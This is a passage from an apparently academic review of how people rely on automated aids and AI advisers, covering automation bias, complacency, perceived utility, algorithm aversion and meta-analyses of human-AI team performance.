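Whether a pair that gets 80% right shows a gain or a loss depends on the baseline. With either aid, the pair scores 2.7 points higher than the person alone. It also scores higher than the weaker aid, but 4.1 points lower than the stronger one. Compared with the best use of a yes-or-no aid, the pair scores 3.5 points lower with the weaker aid and 7.2 points lower with the stronger one.

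We also cannot infer the cause of the loss from its size. With the weaker aid, a person gets about 80% right if she moves her cutoff either a quarter as far as she should or 2.3 times as far as she should. The smaller shift gives the aid too little weight, which is disuse, and the larger shift gives it too much, which is misuse.

This makes the main result of the Army slide experiment (.27 for misuse and .13 for disuse) harder to interpret. In the example with the weaker aid, the ideal person errs on 53% of the slides where the aid is wrong and 6% of those where it is right. The person who gives the aid too little weight errs on 29% and 17%. Her figures resemble the students'. By the Army measure she is more prone to misuse than to disuse, although she should have followed the aid more. A higher error rate on the aid's mistakes is therefore not enough to establish over-reliance. The comparison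 does not prove that the students under-used their aids, because they had different aids and their individual abilities are unknown.

Some researchers do measure against the highest baseline. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared people's performance with models of how they might combine the information they received, from perfectly efficient to highly inefficient. The aid gave them a yes-or-no judgment and an estimate of its certainty. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people often fall short of the best possible performance with such aids, and earlier research suggested that they shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. That would be mild disuse, which an observer could easily miss because the person still responds to the aid.

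The highest baseline, however, assumes that the partners' errors are independent, which may be false. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both draw on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. Similarly, a person and a contrast detector may both miss a camouflaged soldier. If the noise in the two partners' evidence has a correlation of 0.5, the best possible accuracy with the weaker aid drops from 85.6% to 80.7%, even if the aid gives graded evidence. A pair with 80% accuracy then has almost no process loss. Researchers who assume independence without checking it may therefore blame people for failing to use information that the pair never had.

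Attention matters as well as accuracy. The inspector who concentrates less when she has an alarm catches 98 faults in 100 with it. That is below the potential of 99.5, but above the 95 she could catch alone by concentrating. If she gives the attention she saves to another machine, the factory as a whole may benefit.

### Tuning the aid for the pair

Designers often try to improve the pair by improving the aid. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed why this can fail. They considered workplaces such as flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automated subsystem makes a preprogrammed decision about the state of a process and alerts a human monitor.

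The best criterion for an aid working alone can differ from the best one for the aid and the person together. For example, if the person examines only the cases that the aid flags, she can reject its false alarms but can't correct its misses, because she never sees them. The pair may then do better if the aid flags more cases than would be best if it worked alone.

The earlier figures can illustrate this, although the calculation is not Sorkin and Woods's own. Half of the cases contain a fault, both partners have a d′ of 1.5, and the person sets the best cutoff for the cases she sees. An aid with a neutral criterion flags 77% of the faults and 23% of the sound cases. Its accuracy alone is 77.3%, and the pair's is 80.4%. If the designer lowers the aid's criterion by half a standard deviation, it flags 89% of the faults and 40% of the sound cases. Its accuracy alone falls to 74.7%, but the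 pair's rises to 81.9%.

This improvement requires the person to examine 65% of the cases instead of 50%, and to examine each flagged case as carefully as before. If she starts to ignore the aid because of the extra false alarms, the pair could perform worse than with the neutral setting. The best setting therefore depends on how she will respond to it, so testing the aid by itself is not enough to find it.

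### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on these baselines for artificial intelligence. This preregistered meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dated January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, the typical combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores.

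Human-AI combinations beat both partners on average when people alone outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. In announcing the results, MIT Sloan (2024) reported that combinations often fell short on decisions but showed much potential on creative tasks.

These results use the middle baseline, so they probably understate process loss in Steiner's sense. A combination that matched its better partner would show zero process loss, even if the other partner's useful information went unused. A small statistical bias works in the opposite direction by making the better partner look stronger than it is. If a person and an aid are both truly correct 77.3% of the time and researchers test each on 100 slides, the higher of the two scores will average 79.7% by chance. The bias shrinks in larger experiments, but its direction stays the same.

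A pair can do better than the person alone but worse than the better partner, as in the meta-analysis, without anyone loafing. Suppose the person has the stronger aid from the table and tosses a coin whenever the two disagree. The pair's accuracy is then 80.7%, the average of the person's 77.3% and the aid's 84.1%. People who cannot tell when to follow a better aid would produce this pattern however hard they worked.

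*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later analysis by the same team, found the same pattern for generative AI. It used AI agents to search for studies, read them and extract the results, in a system that updates itself as new research appears. The analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35.

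The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. Humans checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The apparent increase in the loss since 2024 is therefore weak evidence that generative AI has made it worse.

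In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. This fits a coordination explanation of process loss, since partners with separate jobs have fewer conflicting judgments to reconcile. But the comparison is exploratory, and the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

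The strongest challenge to the pessimistic reading concerns experimental design. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies that supplied the 2024 data. The typical study had one session with no practice, a median of 30 trials, and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, combinations outperformed the better partner by 0.12 standard deviations, whereas without feedback they fell short by 0.17. Both estimates were compatible with zero, and the evidence that they differed was tentative.

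The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained its output. Combinations tended to beat the better partner by 0.30 standard deviations when people received both explanations and feedback, but fell short by 0.31 with explanations alone. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. However, only 24 effect sizes came from studies with both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

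If they are right, much of the measured loss comes from people misjudging which option is better, which Beck and colleagues call appraisal errors, and practice with feedback should reduce that loss. Some of it would probably remain, because most students in Moes's experiment still ignored a better aid after learning how it had performed.

Berger and colleagues also cite an argument by Jessica Hullman and others that many experiments do not give even an ideally rational participant enough information to identify the correct response. In those experiments, the pair's potential is lower than the highest baseline, so part of the shortfall is due to the experiment rather than the participants.

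## The cognitive explanation: the aid's answer as a shortcut

Mosier and Skitka coined the term automation bias for the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort, such as "if the alarm is silent, the engine is fine". People show automation bias when they rely on a rule like this instead of looking for and weighing evidence. Dzindolet and colleagues made this the cognitive part of their framework and added that it comes in degrees. At the extreme, people adopt the aid's answer at once. In milder cases, they still think about the problem but give the aid's answer too much weight. They cite as an example a 1994 experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from a computer explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan.

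The shortcut definition concerns how a person reaches a decision, and a shortcut often leads to the right one. Over-reliance concerns the outcome, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines it as accepting incorrect advice. A person can accept incorrect advice after careful thought because it was plausible, so counting cases of over-reliance does not show how many people took a shortcut.

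### Automation bias, complacency and the bias toward automation

Automation bias is easy to confuse with two other concepts. The bias toward automation is the initial expectation that a machine will be nearly perfect. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system, usually one that has seemed reliable.

One person can show all three. A pharmacist is given a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Before using it, she assumes it hardly ever makes a mistake, which is the bias toward automation. In her first week, the program clears a prescription that looks odd to her, and she dispenses the drugs without looking them up, which is automation bias. A year later, she no longer opens the list of prescriptions the program failed to process, which is complacency. Her high opinion of the program may have encouraged the later lapses, but they don't require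 it, since a tired pharmacist might copy the answer of a program she considers mediocre.

Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to use a human adviser's decisions as a shortcut just as they use an automated aid's, so in their account automation bias does not require a machine, despite its name. This fits their comparison with groups. But if people copy humans and machines equally readily, an experiment that compares the two will find no difference, however strong the bias is.

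### Advice before and after the decision

The framework's evidence for the shortcut comes from comparing two versions of the hidden-soldier task. In both, students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each. About half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes well camouflaged and sometimes easy to spot. The experimenters told the students that a computer routine scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being.

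In the first version, students saw the routine's answer before giving their own. It was either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. Students had unlimited time to answer and knew that misses and false alarms were equally serious. They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. This version produced the error rates of .27 for misuse and .13 for disuse.

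In the second version, students gave their answer and their confidence rating before they saw the aid's verdict. After the last slide, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the aid had made. Each student then chose whether their own decisions or the aid's would count in ten randomly chosen trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision. Among students who had learned that their aid was far superior, 81% chose their own decisions. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published work with this procedure in 2002, based on three experiments with nearly 275 students.

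Misuse was the more common error when the aid's answer came early enough to serve as a shortcut, and disuse appeared when the answer came too late for that. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that automation bias had caused the misuse, although they called their evidence indirect.

But the two versions differ in more than timing. The first measured errors on individual slides, and students could combine the aid's verdict with what they had seen, for example by following the aid on difficult slides and trusting their eyes on easy ones. The second measured a single choice between two complete records, which students could not combine.

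The choice at the end also could not reveal misuse among students with a far superior aid, because choosing that aid was the better option. They could only rely on it appropriately or disuse it, so finding disuse and no misuse in this group does not show how getting the advice earlier would have affected them.

The incentives also differed. Students in the second version were choosing how to earn coupons, while the framework report mentions no payment in the first. The amount at stake was small. If a student was right on 80% of the slides and her aid on 90%, choosing her own answers would give her one fewer correct decision in ten on average, and she would earn 50 cents less. She might have accepted that loss for the satisfaction of earning the coupons herself.

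The slides also gave students little opportunity to show the behaviour in Mosier and Skitka's definition. A student who doubted the aid could not look at the slide again, and could only compare the aid's verdict with what she remembered from a brief look. If she wasn't sure what she had seen and went along with the aid, she may have used all the evidence she had, whereas a pilot who shuts down an engine without reading the instruments has skipped evidence that was available.

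### Varying only the timing

To isolate the effect of timing, an experimenter would have everyone give final answers on the same cases with the same aid, but require only half of them to commit to an answer before seeing the aid's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) came close to this design in *Who Goes First?*, in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI system. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and rated its advice as less useful.

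This supports the claim that advice has more influence when it comes first. The reason may be that people who see the advice first do not form their own view, or that people who answer first are reluctant to abandon an answer they have put on record. In either case, answering first would reduce agreement with both correct and incorrect advice, so it could replace some misuse with disuse.

Much current research cannot separate these explanations because all participants answer before they see the aid's advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design, known as the judge-advisor system, in which people make a prediction, see the AI's advice and then make a final prediction. Comparing the two predictions shows who changed their mind, which the 2001 slide experiment could not show. But without a group that sees the advice first, the design cannot show whether early advice discourages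 people from thinking.

People who have already answered seem to weigh the advice to some extent. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 trials in which 27 people's first answers differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's, with an odds ratio of 0.58. If that ratio refers to one point on the five-point confidence scale, someone with an even chance of switching at a confidence of three would switch 37% of the time at a confidence of four. The analysis took into account whether the person and the AI were right, but it was exploratory and the sample was small.

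People who have their own view can still rely too much on an aid. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people over-relied on AI advice even when it conflicted with both their own assessment and expert advice. Since these people had other judgements to weigh against the AI's answer, the lack of a judgement of their own cannot fully explain over-reliance.

Other interventions target the shortcut more directly. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), encouraging people to deliberate can reduce over-reliance, although people tend to rate such interventions less favourably. Making it more worthwhile to check the advice can also reduce over-reliance, as expected of cognitive misers, who save thought where it brings little benefit. But this also makes the cognitive and motivational explanations harder to distinguish, since in both, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

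### What the error rates can show

The slide experiment's measure of misuse has a more basic problem, because even an ideal user errs more often when the aid is wrong than when it is right (53% against 6% in the earlier example with the weaker aid). The table extends that example to aids as accurate as the three in the experiment. The calculation, which is not from Dzindolet and colleagues, assumes that half of the slides contain a soldier, that the aid is equally accurate on both kinds of slide, that the person working alone is right 77% of the time, and that the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's.

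| Ideal user's error rate | Aid right 60% of the time | Aid right 75% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the aid is wrong | 32% | 49% | 76% |
| Where the aid is right | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| On all slides | 22% | 18% | 9% |

With the best aid, the ideal user errs on three-quarters of the slides where the aid is wrong. Her overall error rate is still lower than the aid's (10%) and her own without it (23%). But by the experiment's definition, she misuses the aid far more than she disuses it.

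A person who ignores the aid has the same error rate whether it is right or wrong, as long as her errors are unrelated to the aid's. If she gives the aid any weight, she errs more often when it is wrong. The students' higher error rate when the aid was wrong therefore shows only that the aid influenced them.

The two rates also don't show how the students made their decisions. If .27 and .13 are plain error rates, a student could produce both by blindly copying the aid on 14% of the slides, which is automation bias, and ignoring it on the rest, with an error rate of 15%. Another student could produce the same rates without taking a shortcut, by considering every verdict and shifting her cutoff by 0.26 standard deviations in its favour.

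That shift would be about right for an aid that is correct 60% of the time, but it is only a fifth of the ideal shift for one that is correct 90% of the time. The shift is even smaller when calculated with the researchers' curve-based measure. Because the figures pool all three aids, we can't tell from them how any one group behaved, but they make under-reliance on the best aid at least as plausible as over-reliance.

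Another result from the same experiment fits the shortcut explanation better. Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable aids. An ideal user would have adjusted to each aid's accuracy, whereas someone following a fixed rule of thumb would not. But the students learned the aid's accuracy early on and may not have known how much weight to give a figure such as 75%. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that feedback after every trial might have led students to take reliability into account.

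Some researchers measure how often people would have erred anyway by adding a group that works without an aid. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and workers from the online platform Prolific made decisions about tutoring. When an AI system supplied a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors erred 66% of the time and the Prolific workers 75.5%. People who received no suggestions erred significantly less often on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions caused some of the errors.

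But even this comparison does not show that people were unwise to follow the AI. In the table's example, the person errs on 23% of the slides without an aid. If she makes ideal use of an aid that is right 75% of the time, she errs on 49% of the slides it gets wrong. She still makes fewer errors overall, because the aid prevents a larger number on the slides it gets right.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured people's results against the best possible use of an aid. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mainly blue or mainly orange. Each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour, so the difference was slight. In some trials, participants had an aid that was right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how a person might use the aid.

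The participants performed closest to the two least efficient models and well short of the ideal. Their performance was similar whether the aid gave only a verdict or also indicated how strong its evidence was. They would have done better to use the aid's answer as a shortcut, since copying it every time would have made them right on 93% of the images. The large shortfall suggests that they overruled a very good aid too often.

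Bartlett and McCarley also caution against inferring a strategy from people's tendency to say "yes" more readily after an aid's "yes", because any strategy that makes people agree with the aid more often will produce it. To detect a shortcut, researchers need to observe what people do before they answer, such as whether they open the available information and how long they look at it.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

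Some of the best-known evidence of insufficient monitoring comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people operated a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the researchers measured how often participants noticed it.

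For some participants, the routine consistently caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for others it consistently caught nine (56.25%). For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose routine alternated between higher and lower reliability. It made no difference whether the constant level was high or low. This is hard to explain if people watch a machine more closely the worse it performs, because people were better at catching the alternating routine's failures than the consistently poor routine's, even though the alternating routine caught considerably more malfunctions, about 72% on average.

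Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) suggested that all the participants may have begun with similar trust, and that changes in the routine's performance then made some of them more sceptical. They also found that making the signs of a failure more conspicuous did not affect the results. Dzindolet and colleagues offered a different reason why the level of reliability made no difference. In their model, reliability affects reliance only when it changes a person's view of whether the machine performs better than they do.

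The 1993 study also tested people whose only task was monitoring. They detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability varied. The automated routine therefore made people complacent only when they had other tasks to perform at the same time.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. A person with three tasks has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to look less often at a machine that rarely fails. She will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To call her complacent, a researcher has to show that she looked less often than she should have. The slide experiment did not show this.

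The objection is strongest for the routine that caught 87.5% of malfunctions. It is harder to apply to people whose routine consistently missed seven out of 16. They had more reason to watch their routine than people with the alternating routine did, but they caught fewer failures. Differences in the consequences of failures cannot explain this, since both groups did the same tasks in the same simulation.

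### Attention as a rival explanation

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed these findings into a rival explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks moves attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling well. As long as the machine works, nothing bad happens, and the person learns that checking less is safe, which Parasuraman and Manzey called learned carelessness. When the machine fails, the person either misses the problem or acts on a false alert without properly processing the evidence against it.

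The cognitive-miser hypothesis holds that people could think more but prefer not to, whereas in Parasuraman and Manzey's account they may be working as hard as they can and still have too little attention for everything. The 1993 results fit this account better, because people monitored well when monitoring was their only task. If a general reluctance to think had caused the poor monitoring, it should have appeared in the single task too.

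Expertise provides only limited protection against complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a 1998 study in which pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that identified aircraft on conflicting paths several minutes in advance. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they did the job manually.

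People may also be unaware of how they will respond to an automated alert. In another experiment that Parasuraman and Manzey discuss, pilots received a false alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did, which was a commission error. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle after such an alert. This mismatch suggests that asking people about their habits is a poor way to find out whether they use an aid as a shortcut.

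The attention account explains errors on single tasks less well. The students who looked for soldiers had no fuel to manage or aircraft to steer, so competition between tasks cannot explain any over-reliance they showed. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) compared research on human factors with research on health care and also found evidence of automation bias in people with only one task. They proposed that the mental effort of verifying the aid's answer can be enough to cause this bias. Checking a drug recommendation, for instance, may mean comparing several test results and the patient's other medicines.

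Their proposal narrows the gap between the two accounts, because a demanding check uses up attention and a cognitive miser would also want to avoid it. The accounts still differ on what people do with the attention they save. If people move it to other tasks, tracking and fuel management should improve as monitoring gets worse, but not if they are sparing themselves effort. Testing this requires measuring performance on every task, as well as where people look, because the number of missed failures could be the same in both cases.

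## The social explanation: trust in the aid compared with trust in oneself

People may also follow an aid after careful thought because they think it is the better judge, as Mosier and Skitka's authority hypothesis holds. Dzindolet and colleagues adopted the hypothesis with one revision, making reliance depend on how the aid compares with the person using it.

### Perceived utility

Earlier theories of trust in automation were mainly about the machine. Bonnie Muir, one of the first researchers on the subject, drew on work about trust between people to propose that operators trust a machine if it is predictable and dependable, and if they have faith that it will behave as expected in unfamiliar situations. In 1998, Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman defined trust as a person's estimate of the probability that the system will be reliable in a particular situation.

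Dzindolet and colleagues objected that an aid's probability of being right means little on its own. An aid that is right 80% of the time is worth copying for someone who is right 70% of the time, but not for someone who is right 90% of the time. They therefore proposed that reliance depends on perceived utility, which is how accurate people think the aid is compared with themselves.

They drew support from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, in which people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. Participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically and could switch easily. Their use of automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own. One subsystem failed periodically, and Muir's theory predicted that trust would drop sharply after each failure and recover slowly.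 But participants rarely switched during a session, even after a failure. This is weak evidence against Muir, because the subsystem also failed under manual control, so a failure was no reason to expect switching to help.

The idea of perceived utility can be written as a formula, although Dzindolet and colleagues did not do so:

perceived utility = (A − S) + (a − s)

A person decides whether to rely on the aid by comparing their estimate of its reliability with their estimate of their own. If they overrate both by ten points, they still make the right choice because the errors cancel out. They choose wrongly only when the errors differ by enough to make the less reliable of the two seem more reliable.

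Dzindolet and colleagues used the comparison between trust in the aid and trust in oneself to explain why some studies found more over-reliance on more reliable systems, while the flight-simulator and slide experiments did not. But the explanation fits the slide experiment badly. On this account, a student who thought she was right 80% of the time would have rejected the aid that was right 60% of the time and followed the one that was right 90% of the time. For reliability to make no difference, nearly all the students must have rated themselves above the best aid or below the worst. In the first case they would have ignored every aid, and in the second they would have copied every aid, including its mistakes, but their error rates fit neither pattern.

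An overall comparison of trust in the aid with trust in oneself is also too coarse for decisions about single cases. A radiologist who is better than her software overall may still be right to defer to it on a blurred image. The link between confidence and switching in the 2026 analysis of AI-assisted decisions suggests that people repeat the comparison for each case.

### Two errors in the comparison

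Dzindolet and colleagues expected people to overrate themselves. They cited research showing that people exaggerate their contribution to a group's work and overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time. If operators have the same self-serving biases, they will underestimate how much a good aid could help them.

The evidence for this from studies of aids is indirect. In a 2000 experiment, Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found less disuse when feedback showed students that the aid had outperformed them. The feedback might have lowered the students' opinion of themselves, but it could equally have raised their opinion of the aid.

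The evidence for the opposite error, the bias toward automation, is more direct. Before the students saw any slides, the experimenters told half of them that they would see the contrast detector's decisions and the other half that they would see the previous participant's. Both groups knew that their aid was not perfect. When asked how many errors their aid would make over 200 slides, the students predicted an average of 14.19 for the machine and 46.17 for the human, or accuracy of about 93% and 77%.

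The human adviser was another student who had seen each slide only briefly, so participants could reasonably expect software to do better, and their higher forecast for the machine was not necessarily a bias. The forecast is wrong only if the aid does worse than 93%. Expectations may also vary with the machines people know. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers, including Halpin and others in 1973, had found negative initial expectations of automation.

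### How high expectations lead to disuse

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) found that participants generally preferred to rely on themselves. When asked, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but in their actual choices they were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one. The paper explains this discrepancy by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general belief that machines do not make mistakes. On this account, a machine's errors stand out more than a person's because they violate that belief, so people who expect a lot of a machine may end up using it too little.

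The students' forecasts show how this could work. Suppose the machine makes 20 errors in 200 slides and the human makes 40. That is about six more errors than the students predicted for the machine and about six fewer than they predicted for the human. They would be disappointed in the machine and pleasantly surprised by the human, even though the machine made half as many errors.

Disappointment alone should not cause disuse, however. Someone who now believes that the machine makes 20 errors and the human makes 40 should still prefer the machine. Her opinion of the machine has to fall below its true accuracy, and far enough to change her choice, as in this invented example:

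| | True accuracy | Belief at the start | Belief after seeing the aid fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| Student | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Aid's advantage | +10 points | +8 points | −5 points |

A failure on an easy slide could cause such a fall in trust. Suppose the aid misses a soldier standing in plain view on a bare hillside. The student may conclude that it has no chance of finding a camouflaged one. But a slide that is easy for her may be hard for software that detects contrasts, so its mistake on this one is weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

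The evidence she sees also favours her own judgment, because she remembers the aid's obvious mistakes but never learns of many of her own. She knows that the aid was wrong about the soldier on the hillside. But when the aid is right about a hidden soldier and she is wrong, she does not find out unless somebody gives her feedback.

In 2006, Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson ran two experiments with a target-detection task. Some participants had an aid that erred on easy trials, and others had one that erred only on difficult trials. The first group trusted the aid less and performed worse overall. They also disagreed with the aid more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

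Dzindolet and four co-authors followed the change in trust more closely in three studies published in 2003, again with students looking for soldiers on slides. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even an aid that was more accurate than they were. The researchers then told some students why the aid might err, for example because it looked for human-like shapes and the shading of a tree can look like one. These students kept more of their trust after seeing errors and relied on the aid more.

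But the explanation raised reliance on inferior aids as much as on superior ones. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do, and they use "resolution" for how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability. The explanation raised trust without improving its resolution.

Whether such an explanation helps therefore depends on how accurate the aid is. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, and an explanation leads her to follow the aid in 20 more decisions out of 100, regardless of how difficult they are. If the aid is right 90% of the time, she makes two more correct decisions, and if it is right 70% of the time, she makes two fewer. A company that adds reassuring explanations to all its aids could therefore increase trust in them without improving results on average.

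### The reasons students gave for relying on themselves

In one experiment where the choice came at the end, the researchers asked students to justify their decision in writing. Twenty-three percent of participants explained their disuse by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Perceived utility predicts this reason, but most students gave other reasons.

Among students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, 71% justified relying on themselves by saying that they would not earn more with the aid. They were correct, and their choice did not meet the definition of disuse. But this reason does not explain why they relied on themselves instead of choosing at random.

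Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In her 1975 experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given one wanted $1.96. The students were in a similar position, because they chose after finishing the slides and neither option gave them more influence over their earnings. However, none of the reasons the report quotes mentions control. The students may just have preferred to be paid for their own work.

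Of the 55 students with a human aid, 24 (43.64%) wrote that they felt a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with nine of the 54 (16.67%) with an automated aid. One student wrote that being paid for her own performance "seems more 'fair' to me". The difference makes sense if people feel uneasy about earning money from another student's work but not from a machine's.

Moral obligation therefore cannot explain why people disused machines more than human aids in the 2002 experiments, because it should have had the opposite effect. If both findings are sound, another factor must have increased disuse of the machines enough to outweigh it, and the perfect-automation schema is one candidate.

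The students' written reasons are not a reliable guide to what caused their choices. They gave the reasons after choosing, and may have been looking for a respectable way to justify an instinctive choice. Some may also have said they wanted to earn it themselves because that sounds better than saying they didn't believe the figures they were given.

### Appraisal errors and action errors

People who distrust the aid because they underrate it make an appraisal error, while those who know the aid is better but turn it down out of a sense of fairness make an action error. Beck and colleagues also identified recognition errors, in which people do not realise that they can choose between automation and doing the task manually.

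Feedback can correct only appraisal errors. To prevent action errors, designers have to change what people want from the choice, for example by making accuracy matter more to them or by removing the feeling that using the aid is cheating.

The choice of the 81% of students who preferred their own decisions to those of a far superior aid looks like a clear action error, since they knew the score, though some may have made an appraisal error instead by putting the score down to luck. Luck would be a poor explanation for a large gap. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 20. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, the aid would lead by at least that much only about once in 400 times. A student without training in statistics might not know this.

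Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human-Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, tried to separate the two errors by varying people's personal stake in the alternative to the machine. ("Intent error" is their later name for an action error.) They told all participants how many errors the machine and the human had made. Some participants then chose between the machine and their own performance, and others between the machine and another person's performance. The researchers expected those with a personal stake to show what they called John Henry effects, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill and died of the effort.

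Participants who could rely on themselves disused the machine more and misused it less than those who could rely on another person. That is, people with a personal stake rejected the machine more often whether it was good or bad, as they would if they wanted to beat it. If the stake had only made them worse at judging the options, both errors should have increased.

Self-serving bias could also produce this pattern. A participant may accept that she made 40 errors but blame them on a slow start and expect to improve. She would then sincerely believe that she will outperform the aid. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask people just before they choose whether they or the aid will do better, and count only the cases where people choose against their own forecast.

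### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on forecasting has produced similar results but uses different terms for them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In some of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts were less likely to choose it over an inferior human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

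In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People who estimated quantities such as the weight of a person in a photograph relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

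The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and her co-authors mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm fail, while aversion appeared in people who had. Participants in the soldier experiments also began with high expectations of the aid and then rejected it. The weaker effect when people's own estimates were involved also fits the idea that people compare the adviser with themselves.

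People who reject an automated aid's advice are not always averse to machines, though. Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants showed high disuse of both. If the study had tested only the automated aid, the result might have been interpreted as distrust of machines.

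Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a partial remedy in 2018. People were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the amount of adjustment allowed made little difference. This is better evidence for the role of control than the students' written reasons, because the researchers varied control directly. A small adjustment can't improve accuracy much, so people seem to value control for its own sake.

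Evidence on current AI advisers points more often to too much trust. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared how accurate people thought large language models' answers were with their actual accuracy. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Similarly, in the 2003 study, an explanation increased reliance on both good and bad aids. When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to reflect the models' own uncertainty, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models they tested are no longer the latest, so the size of the overestimate may have changed.

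One reason for the difference may be that people often fail to notice a language model's mistakes, and so have no reason to lower their initial expectations. The students could see that the aid had missed a soldier in plain view, but a false statement in a well-written answer looks much like a true one.

People's general attitudes toward these systems are a poor guide to how they use them. In 2025, Nicole Gillespie and colleagues published a survey with KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Because the two figures describe different groups, they do not prove that the same people distrust AI and rely on it anyway, but they suggest that low stated trust offers little protection against misuse.

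### Whether relative trust is social

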